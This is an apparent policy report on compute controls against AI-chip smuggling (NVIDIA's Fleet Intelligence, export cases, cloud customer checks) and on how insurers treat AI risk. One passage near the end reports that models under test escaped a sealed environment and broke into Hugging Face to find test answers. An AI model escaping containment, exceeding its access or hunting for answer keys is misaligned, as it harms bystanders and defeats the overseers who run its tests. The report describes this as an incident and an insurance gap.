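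NVIDIA released the software for general use, free, in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to the company's announcement, it works on three generations of data center chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also uses attestation to check each chip's firmware daily, but only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100, the software therefore gives no signed proof of which chip is reporting. That is a serious gap for export enforcement because, as Transformer notes, vendors at a Shenzhen market were openly selling H100s.

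The May announcement didn't mention smuggling either. Then, on November 30, NVIDIA described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for government export audits. The company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

### How far the software has got

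Fleet Intelligence has shipped and, by Nvidia's count, is running on more than 100,000 data center chips. That is a small share of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold that could run it. If 5 million were in use, 100,000 would be 2 percent. Smuggling is a concern for chips outside the United States, but Nvidia hasn't said how many of the 100,000 are there.

The figure is also weak evidence of demand for location checks, because the software is free and helps operators keep their chips working. Nvidia named two companies that tried it early, Lambda and IREN. A Lambda executive praised its failure alerts but didn't mention location.

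Outsiders can check only part of the software. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on the customer's servers, but the signed evidence goes to Nvidia's own verification service, and the customer decides which machines to enroll. Export officials can use the records in audits, though Nvidia's announcement includes no audit results.

Until November 30 there was no penalty for leaving the software off. Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement will start or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. Nvidia could stop supplying it with chips, and that threat would probably be enough to make it comply. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped it get approved.

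The requirement leaves out American neoclouds, the largest cloud companies, and businesses that run their own chips. A buyer that doesn't call itself a cloud company might therefore avoid it.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the Chip Security Act, telling Congress that its tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." At the time, Nvidia was giving away software that could indicate a chip's location.

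Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill asked. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

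Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has a reason to remember the conversation that way, but his account is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop." The bill is also less demanding than the word "tracking" suggests, since the version Foster discussed would allow site inspections or company statements instead of timed signals.

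Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "feasible." Engineers have shown that timing can locate a cooperative chip, but nobody has published an error rate for millions of chips in many countries, some owned by people who want to cheat. The trade associations wanted the technology validated at global scale before Congress required it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because a company that opposes deployment can always say the technology hasn't been deployed widely enough.

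Fleet Intelligence could help settle the question. With 100,000 chips enrolled, Nvidia could compare the software's location estimates with the known addresses of its customers' data centers and publish the errors. Nvidia has not included such a comparison in any of its announcements about the software.

### Why the industry objects

The industry's better arguments are about foreign customers. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, argues that other governments could see mandatory location checks as giving the United States a permanent view into computers in their countries. Even if the checks reveal no data, a government that suspects they do could require local hardware or favor a Chinese supplier that promises no such checks.

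China's questioning of Nvidia shows that this suspicion is real. Nvidia also had sales at stake, because President Trump said he would allow exports of its H200 chip to China in the same week that the company confirmed its software. A Chinese buyer choosing between an H200 and a Huawei chip might well reject the one that American lawmakers wanted to track. So for location verification, M in the earlier inequality (the profit lost from customers who leave) could be large even if the feature cost almost nothing to build.

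An opt-in program is much easier for foreign customers to trust because they can read its code, see what data it sends, and remove it. But those same features make it weak evidence for anyone who doubts the customer. A tool that the customer can't switch off would provide better evidence but would be harder to sell abroad.

TechNet also points out that some data centers have little or no internet connection, for security. They can't answer timed signals from outside, so export officials would have to send inspectors. Exempting these data centers from all checks would give smugglers an easy excuse. TechNet worries, too, that a hastily built security feature could give hackers a new way in, which is a good reason to test the feature first. TechNet would prefer that engineers agree on technical standards before Congress writes a law, and that the government meanwhile spend more on enforcement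 and cooperation with allies.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, already used similar location-tracking technology to follow its own AI chips across its data centers and protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If they are right, location tracking has a private use that needed no law. However, Alphabet owned the chips, so it had no foreign buyer to reassure, and its aim was to prevent theft, while export officials also have to monitor the chips' owners.

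### Testing opt-in tracking against smuggling cases

In many diversion cases the buyer is a suspect, and with an opt-in tool the buyer decides whether anyone can see the chips.

| Case | Status | Who would have decided whether to install the software |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Texas company that sent Nvidia chips abroad illegally | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 | The smuggler |
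| Three men in Singapore, reportedly linked to shipments to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek | Charged with fraud in 2025 | The buyers under suspicion |
| Three men linked to Supermicro, who allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors | Charged in the United States in 2026 | Whoever ran the site with the replicas |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company | Under US investigation, according to news reports | Megaspeed |

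Only the first of these cases has produced an admission of guilt. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the think tank IAPS told Transformer that single shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Shell companies often move these chips, and they have no reason to use a dashboard that monitors chip health.

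Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his public position as the cases accumulated. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, that Nvidia would continue to investigate, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

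Opt-in tracking can still help if nearly all honest owners join, because diverted chips then make up a large share of the untracked ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Nvidia has sold a million chips abroad, that smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, and that no smuggler installs the tracking software. If 30 percent of honest owners install it, 706,000 chips are untracked and fewer than 3 percent of those are diverted, so an inspector who picked one at random would almost always find a chip that hadn't been diverted. If 99 percent of honest owners install it, only 29,800 chips are untracked, and two-thirds of those are diverted.

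| Honest owners who install the software | Chips that don't report | Share of those that smugglers diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 706,000 | 2.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 118,000 | 17 percent |
| 99 percent | 29,800 | 67 percent |

The software is a useful anti-smuggling tool only if almost everybody uses it, and current use is far below that level. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds could bring use close to that level among neoclouds. Someone would also have to compare the list of chips sold with those reporting, and visit the sites where the two differ. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

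### Why Nvidia made the tool mandatory

The Fleet Intelligence requirement came at the end of a difficult month for Nvidia. On November 12, the board reportedly forced Huang to resign after news reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on November 16, and the next day Nvidia announced a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The board reinstated Huang around November 23. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before House investigators questioned him.

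Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also supported a statute to back the remote access rule and said it would apply the rule worldwide.

With so many pressures in the same few weeks, nobody outside the company can say which of them mattered. Nvidia might have wanted to influence the defense bill, reassure investors, find out where its chips were, or prepare to comply with the new rule. A company's public statements are poor evidence of its motives because it would describe them favorably whatever they were.

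It is also unclear what Nvidia would have done if Congress had never taken an interest. The company already monitored hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud service, so it could easily have turned that experience into a maintenance product for customers. Location checks are harder to explain that way. If many customers had been asking for them, Nvidia would probably have advertised them in May 2026, and it didn't. This is weak evidence that political pressure drove this part of the software. Some customers may have wanted the feature, and Nvidia may have kept quiet about it because others, especially in China, would have disliked it. No similar chipmaker was free from the threat of a law, so a proper comparison isn't possible.

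### What cloud companies check

Cloud companies have good commercial reasons to know who is paying them. A large rental usually involves a signed contract and a credit check, and American companies must screen customers against sanctions lists. They have had much less reason to ask who ultimately owns a customer, because until November 2026 Chinese-owned customers could usually rent chips.

The known rentals to Chinese companies are large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers in the region have signed five- to seven-year contracts.

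The sellers had no legal reason to turn away INF Tech or Tencent, one of the best-known companies in China, so better identity checks would not have stopped these deals. Both went ahead under a system that relied on each cloud company's own judgment. The November rule now requires a license for chips for deals this large. A B200 scores about 36,000 on the rule's performance measure, so Tencent's 15,000 chips total roughly 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 about seven times.

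Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, according to reports cited in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent, which implies that China has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. The true number could be quite different, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are, but the estimate is far too large for a few careless sellers to explain.

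Checks on workloads are rarer still. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they have the technical ability. Even without a law requiring it, they sometimes act when somebody else finds misuse. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records without reading the customer's data.

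Large cloud companies probably make better gatekeepers than small ones, though the evidence is indirect. They have bigger compliance departments, and losing one customer hurts them less. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns in a 2026 policy brief that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security teams of the largest providers. It adds that a shortage of AI chips may lead customers to prioritize quick access over security.

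The brief is about software flaws, however, and it finds shortcomings at the large companies too. Google's cloud division paid outside researchers about $3.6 million in a year for reporting flaws, yet providers still don't fully disclose the flaws they fix themselves. In 2024, Microsoft and Google promised to publish identifiers, but only for flaws they judge critical. There seems to be no comparable public record of how often any cloud company, large or small, refuses a customer because of who owns it or what it does.

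Even a careful company can miss a disguised customer. Tan notes that a buyer can hide its ownership behind shell companies, mask its location with a virtual private network, and split a training run among several data centers. Tan expects cloud companies to bear most of the cost of checking for all of this, and thinks that cost could lead some foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead.

### A bill to let companies report their customers

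In June 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign customers were using U.S. data centers to train AI models (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026). Gottheimer said it would also give companies the "legal clarity" to report suspected misuse.

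Privacy law is part of the reason a cloud company needs a law before it can report a suspicious customer. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the government a customer's records. Exceptions include cases where someone's life is in danger or the company needs to protect its own property. A Chinese company that trains a model and pays its bills on time doesn't obviously fit either exception.

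Another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with one another. But training a model isn't a cyberattack. The law also lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council.

Companies also had little to report. In June 2026 a Chinese company could legally train a model on rented chips in Virginia, so a cloud company that told the government about it would have exposed a customer who had done nothing illegal. It would have risked a lawsuit and lost business to competitors that kept quiet. The November rule doesn't change this for data centers inside the United States.

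Cloud companies could disclose large training runs without a new law. The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, and a company could write that consent into its contracts. But a customer who objected could sign with another company, and no single cloud company gains much by going first.

### Restrictions that AI developers set themselves

AI developers have been stricter than cloud companies about who owns their customers. Anthropic barred customers in China from using its models, but a Chinese company could still get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

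An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a few percent of its sales, which were then running at about $5 billion a year. This is the clearest case so far of an AI company giving up revenue by refusing customers it could legally serve.

Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. It said it was worried about Chinese military and intelligence services, and it has long supported export controls. It also said that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models to help train competing ones, which would hurt its business. A cloud company has that second reason only if it also develops models, because otherwise a customer that trains a good model on its chips isn't competing with it.

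Other developers check identity more than ownership. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers for a government-issued identity document before they can use its most advanced models through its programming interface. A criminal with no record and a valid passport could pass that check, but the check makes it harder for someone whose account OpenAI has closed to return under a new name.

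These rules control access to a developer's own models, so a company that Anthropic turns away can still rent chips and run a model that anyone can download. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well a developer enforces its ownership rule, since it doesn't publish its customer list.

A developer can act on a much larger scale when the government orders it to. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary informed Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS reports that Anthropic shut down access to the models in response, although it was unclear whether the order covered use over the internet. Anthropic's voluntary rule had cost it a few percent of its revenue, and it is hard to imagine a company refusing every foreign customer by choice.

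### The companies that sell verification

In June 2026, companies that sell proof of where chips are and what they run signed a letter calling for a mandate. This suggests that private demand for such proof is not strong, since strong demand should let these companies do well without government help.

The letter doesn't prove that private demand is absent. Almost any company would welcome a law that required people to buy its product, even if business was already good. Verification companies also compete with Nvidia, which gives Fleet Intelligence away. A mandate for independent checks would create demand that Nvidia's free software couldn't meet.

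Still, the letter fits the rest of the record. Operators willingly install software that warns them about overheating chips, but few seem eager to pay for proof of location, which mostly benefits a government.

The letter could also make voluntary adoption more likely. Verification companies expect to profit from a mandate, so they have a reason to fund some of the campaigning that, in Maxwell and colleagues' theory, makes the threat of a law credible. Their lobbying makes a law more likely, which gives chipmakers and cloud companies more reason to offer some controls before one passes.

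## Market record: what insurers of AI demand and what they exclude

In 2026, many of the largest insurers were looking for ways to stop covering AI. A few specialists started selling AI policies, but their published conditions concern software and management, not chips. Companies that sell proof of where chips are would benefit if insurers required policyholders to provide it.

### The 2026 exclusion forms

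Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues them over bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms that exclude losses from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists what each one excludes. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the coverage for a company's products and finished work.

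The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). This definition includes both chatbots that draft emails and agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Both figures appear in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, which takes the approval rate from the news site The Information. The filers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. W.R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could therefore lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI,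 even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

An approved exclusion may not be in any policy yet. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects many insurers to adopt the available forms soon. Nobody outside the industry can say how many have done so, and the number will become clear only as customers renew their policies.

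CSIS also reproduces a chart that overstates how far insurers have retreated. It compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But some of those combinations were never covered. For example, product liability insurance never covered discrimination in hiring, with or without AI. Businesses buy employment insurance for that, and the chart shows it as still available. A count of the losses that no policy covers would be more informative.

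### How much cover is silent

Until the exclusions take effect, most AI losses fall under policies that don't mention AI, known as silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under such policies as of March 2026. Most of that exposure is in cyber, general liability, and technology errors and omissions policies, and in policies that protect company directors (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

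Press coverage credits the 90 percent figure to AIUC, the startup that employs Trout, but the paper takes it from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the London market, surveyed 144 people in the business in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. "Over 90 percent" is therefore a guess by people who know the market well, though "most" is a safe reading of the evidence.

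Those people also have something to sell. The paper recommends that insurers offer explicit AI policies and reward customers who hold a robust certificate. Four of its 37 authors work for AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, and three work for Aon, which earns money when companies buy insurance. The paper discloses the conflict of interest where it compares AIUC's standard with others. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

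Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who have no product to sell, also argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted." They point out that ordinary policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks.

They may be right that customers will get paid, although a policy that doesn't mention AI is a poor guarantee of it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. For compute controls, who wins these disputes matters less than how insurers price the cover. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risk. A customer whose policy doesn't mention AI therefore pays the same premium with or without a control.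 This is the case in the earlier worked example where the developer doesn't buy a control.

### Why an exclusion sets no standard

Suppose two hospitals use AI to summarize patient records. One pays extra for confidential computing and checks the attestation reports before every job, and the other does neither. If their insurer adds the exclusion CG 40 47 to both policies, neither hospital is covered for injuries the AI causes. The first hospital gets no insurance benefit from its controls, and the insurer has no reason to ask about them.

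Exclusions do remove moral hazard, because a hospital that must pay for its own AI accidents can't be careless at an insurer's expense. The hospital might take more care or use less AI, but nobody tells it which precautions work or inspects them. CSIS, a think tank, calls this regulation by withdrawal. It argues that insurers of cars, workplaces and pollution eventually offered cover in exchange for good practice, but that insurers have so far only refused to cover AI.

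A narrower kind of exclusion could create some demand for evidence. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company that supplied the AI model. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of business use, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. To apply the exclusion, a claims adjuster would need logs of what the system received, what it did and which version was running, to determine whether the fault lay in the supplier's model or the customer's own software. Attestation could make such logs harder to fake, though Trout and colleagues ask only for ordinary logs.

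Under the same exclusion, a business's insurer would no longer pay for a supplier's failures. It would therefore also have no reason to care how the supplier or its cloud company manages the chips, which is where compute controls belong.

### Who sells AI cover, and on what terms

Businesses seem to want explicit AI cover. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90 percent said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But respondents did not have to commit to buying it, and the market is still small.

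The table draws mainly on CSIS, which puts the top limits among the specialists at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Highest limit | What the insurer asks for or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, a German reinsurer | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | CSIS gives none | Agrees on the target with the customer. It evaluated one insured product, a mortgage-screening tool, itself |
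| Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's syndicates | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million | CSIS describes no specific condition |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million | Certification against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| CFC, a British specialist | AI losses, written into seven existing kinds of policy since June 2026 | CSIS gives none | CSIS describes no specific condition |
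| Beazley, another British specialist | AI risks, subject to underwriting | CSIS gives none | Answers to a set of questions about how the customer governs its AI |
| Testudo, a startup | Lawsuits over generative AI, for medium and large businesses that use it | CSIS gives none | Pays on claims made while the policy is in force |

Munich Re's product shows how an insurer can cover AI without understanding why it fails. Suppose a bank and Munich Re agree that a screening tool should make errors in no more than 2 percent of cases. If it makes errors in 5 percent, the policy pays out. The insurer needs good test data and a clear definition of an error. It doesn't need to know which chip ran the tool, because an error costs the bank the same amount wherever the chip is.

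Trout and colleagues propose a formula that would let insurers price a wider range of AI systems:

**Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Severity is the cost of a typical incident, probability is the chance of an incident per use, and exposure is how much the customer uses the system. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry where it is used. The accumulation factor adds an amount for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

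If a company's agent handles a million conversations a year, and each has a one in 10 million chance of an incident costing $400,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. With made-up factors of 1.5 for a risky sector and 1.2 for accumulation, and a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is $80,000. A compute control would affect the premium through the system factor. If the insurer thought that renting from a cloud company with attested chips made the system 10 percent safer, the premium would fall to $72,000.

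No cloud company would change its chips to save one customer $8,000 a year. If 10,000 of its customers could each save that much, for a total of $80 million a year, it might well offer the feature to win their business. Insurers would first have to agree that the control justifies a discount, and it's hard to see why it would justify as much as 10 percent off coverage for most businesses' AI losses.

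### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's offer is the most demanding of these. The company launched publicly in July 2025 to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee.

AIUC's customers have to meet a standard called AIUC-1. The January 2026 version, which LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces, has 49 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. For example, a company must filter malicious inputs, keep its customers' data separate from one another, log what its agent does, and have a plan for when the agent causes serious harm. It must also have guardrails against using the agent for cyberattacks or to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

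Some of these controls require only written promises, but five require a qualified third party to test the system at least every three months. The testers look for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, false statements, unsafe use of software tools, and any other risks the customer has named. The company has to reach set scores to be certified. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, whereas ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, will probably change about once every five years.

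In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder. CSIS fairly describes this as "verification purchased voluntarily because it unlocks insurance." An outsider checks the controls, and a company that fails loses access to AIUC's cover, so AIUC-1 reaches the two higher degrees of compliance without any law. Since June 2026, certified companies listed in a security registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark there.

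One named policyholder isn't enough to show that a market exists, however. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers that the certificate's weight will depend on how AIUC structures and governs it and on whether others accept it. AIUC writes the standard and profits when companies need it. But to the extent that AIUC or the insurers behind it carry the risk, it also loses money if a certified agent causes expensive claims, so it has a better reason to be strict than an auditor who is only paid a fee.

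### Searching the terms for chips

If private insurers were already pushing for compute controls, AIUC-1 would be a likely place to find them. None of the 49 controls in its January 2026 version mentions chips, hardware attestation, or the amount of computation used in training, though a few cover related subjects.

| Compute control | Closest requirement in AIUC-1 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
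| Location verification | Record where the company processes AI data | Any technical check that the record is true |
| Attestation | Protect the place where the model runs with encryption and access controls | Signed evidence from the chip |
| Confidential computing | Set criteria for choosing a cloud company or using one's own machines | Any rule that the machine's operator must not be able to read the data |
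| KYC checks | Control and monitor who can use the AI system | Who owns the customer |
| Reporting of large training runs | None | Everything |
| Limits on use | Guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | Anything done on the same chips outside the certified system |
| Remote disabling | None | Everything |

Trout and colleagues say the gaps exist because AIUC-1 is for businesses that build or use agents and has no controls for the cloud companies and model developers that supply those businesses.

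The paper's advice to underwriters has the same gaps. It suggests asking whether an agent deals with the public, how much it can do without approval, who supervises it and how much that person knows about AI. The technical items it lists are filters, access settings, the origin of training data and the ability to return to an earlier version. It doesn't suggest asking where the chips are or whether they support attestation.

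The paper also proposes that cloud companies and model developers regularly send insurers data about their customers, including which model version a customer runs, how often safety filters block its requests, and which tools its agents use. Insurers would also be asking for the volume of text that the models process, which is close to a compute record. But that volume measures how heavily a business uses an agent, and wouldn't show that a developer was training a dangerous new model.

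The standard exclusion forms apply regardless of hardware, so they don't encourage compute controls either. Insurers could still demand controls privately. They negotiate terms with large customers one at a time, and an underwriter could ask a developer about its chips without publishing the question. AIUC could also change its standard quickly. At the next quarterly revision, it could add a signed location check to its rule on recording processing locations. Customers who needed the check to keep their certificates would then ask cloud companies for it.

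### Chips as insured property and as collateral

Data center insurers and lenders have a more direct interest in chips, because they lose money if the chips burn, go missing or turn out not to exist. Lenders have large sums at stake. In 2023, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips.

Loans against equipment commonly require the borrower to keep it at agreed places, insure it and let the lender inspect it. A chip-backed loan on these terms already includes a kind of location rule, enforced by the threat of default. Inspection is the weak point, because the replica servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme could fool a bank's inspector as easily as an export official. Attestation would expose the replicas. It would also help catch a borrower who pledged the same chips to two banks, if each bank kept the chips' signed identities and the two compared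 lists.

Violations of export law threaten lenders more than property insurers. Commercial property policies usually exclude seizure by a government, so if American officials confiscated smuggled chips, the insurer wouldn't pay and the lender would lose its collateral. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center that takes on a large Chinese tenant without a license also risks losing access to new chips, and with it some of the income needed to repay the loan. A careful lender therefore has a reason, created mostly by the law, to demand ownership checks on tenants.

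Lenders are unlikely to want a way to disable data center chips remotely. Some American car lenders fit a device that stops the engine from starting when a borrower misses payments, but a data center's chips earn the money that repays the loan, so turning them off would make default more likely. A lender would usually do better to sell the chips to another operator, and chips that a stranger might be able to disable would sell for less.

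These are reasons to expect some location and identity checks in data center finance, but they don't show how common such checks are. Most of the policies and loan agreements are private, so it is unclear whether any of them require signed evidence from the chips. None of these reasons gives a lender cause to limit what a paying, lawful tenant trains.

### Frontier developers are larger than their insurance

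The companies whose accidents worry safety advocates most have the least insurance relative to their possible losses. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, with Aon as broker. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and is paying it from its own funds, according to CSIS. A policy as large as OpenAI's, paid out in full, would have left Anthropic with $1.2 billion to pay, and AIUC's highest limit would have covered a thirtieth of the settlement.

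Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models, meaning that insurers won't commit enough money to cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked at insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, so there would be no outside insurer to require controls.

The lawsuits that developers face today also have little to do with compute. Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books. OpenAI faces copyright claims from The New York Times and a group of authors, and a claim from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Location checks and attestation would not have prevented any of these cases, so an insurer studying them would ask about training data and how a chatbot responds to people in distress.

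In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident much closer to what compute controls are for. Models it was testing for hacking ability escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. They did little lasting damage, but they hurt a bystander, which is the kind of accident described in Trout's earlier work as most suitable for insurance. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most cyber policies pay for attacks by an unauthorized person or for malicious code that a person deploys. An AI model acting by itself doesn't clearly fit either definition.

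Attestation probably wouldn't have stopped the escape, because the chips were running software that OpenAI had chosen to run. Closer monitoring of the traffic leaving the test machines might have stopped it. Insurers had good reason to ask about such monitoring, but the industry's visible move has been toward another exclusion. On July 10, eleven days before OpenAI's disclosure, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting forms to exclude AI agents.

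Contracts also limit insurers' ability to put pressure on developers by suing them. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees from the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. If a company that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year loses $10 million because of a faulty model, its insurer could recover at most $200,000. Developers promise to cover some copyright claims against their customers, but for most other losses the customer's insurer has almost no financial leverage over the developer.

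### Which insurability tests AI fails

Insurers have a standard way of deciding whether they can cover a new risk, based on nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The criteria include whether losses happen at random, how large they can get, and whether customers can afford the premium. The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it violated three and met only one comfortably.

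CSIS relies on this assessment but describes it inconsistently. Its summary of findings lists the three failures as maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, but the chapter that explains them lists average loss instead of loss frequency. Both versions include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, the failures that matter most for compute controls.

Maximum possible loss is a problem because insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Warehouse fires fit that model, but a defect in a popular AI model could harm thousands of insured businesses in the same week, and insurers would face all their claims together. No compute control changes that, because the businesses would still be using the same AI model.

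The average loss is hard to estimate because AI losses vary widely. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay 812 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic's settlement was roughly two million times as large. The frequency of losses is also hard to estimate because insurers have few records of incidents, and AI changes so quickly that old records are misleading.

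Customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI, so a careless customer can pass for a careful one. CSIS considers this information asymmetry the most basic of the failures. Compute controls can fix part of the problem, because attestation can show an insurer that a customer runs the software it described in its application. But insurers mostly want to know what the customer uses AI for, whether a person checks the results, and what happens after a mistake, and even perfectly reliable attestation would not show them that.

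### Four proposals to bring insurers back

CSIS recommends four measures:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report ordinary ones anonymously and voluntarily, and a law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance commissioners would work with federal agencies to judge how broad exclusions should be, map the losses that businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI.
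- Congress would prepare a backstop for catastrophes. Each company would bear a first layer of loss, the industry would share the next, and the government would pay only above that.
- Governments would license independent organizations to verify AI systems, and speed up work on standards for them to check against.

The database would help compute controls most in the long run. Insurers can't justify a discount for attestation until they know whether customers who use it have fewer or smaller losses. They could learn this from the database, but only if incident reports recorded which controls were running, and CSIS doesn't propose collecting that information.

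The fourth proposal warrants more caution because the idea of licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, the nonprofit that, as the CSIS study discloses, paid for the study. CSIS presents the AIUC paper as part of a broad consensus on incident data, but one of the paper's authors also works for Fathom, so the study and the paper aren't fully independent.

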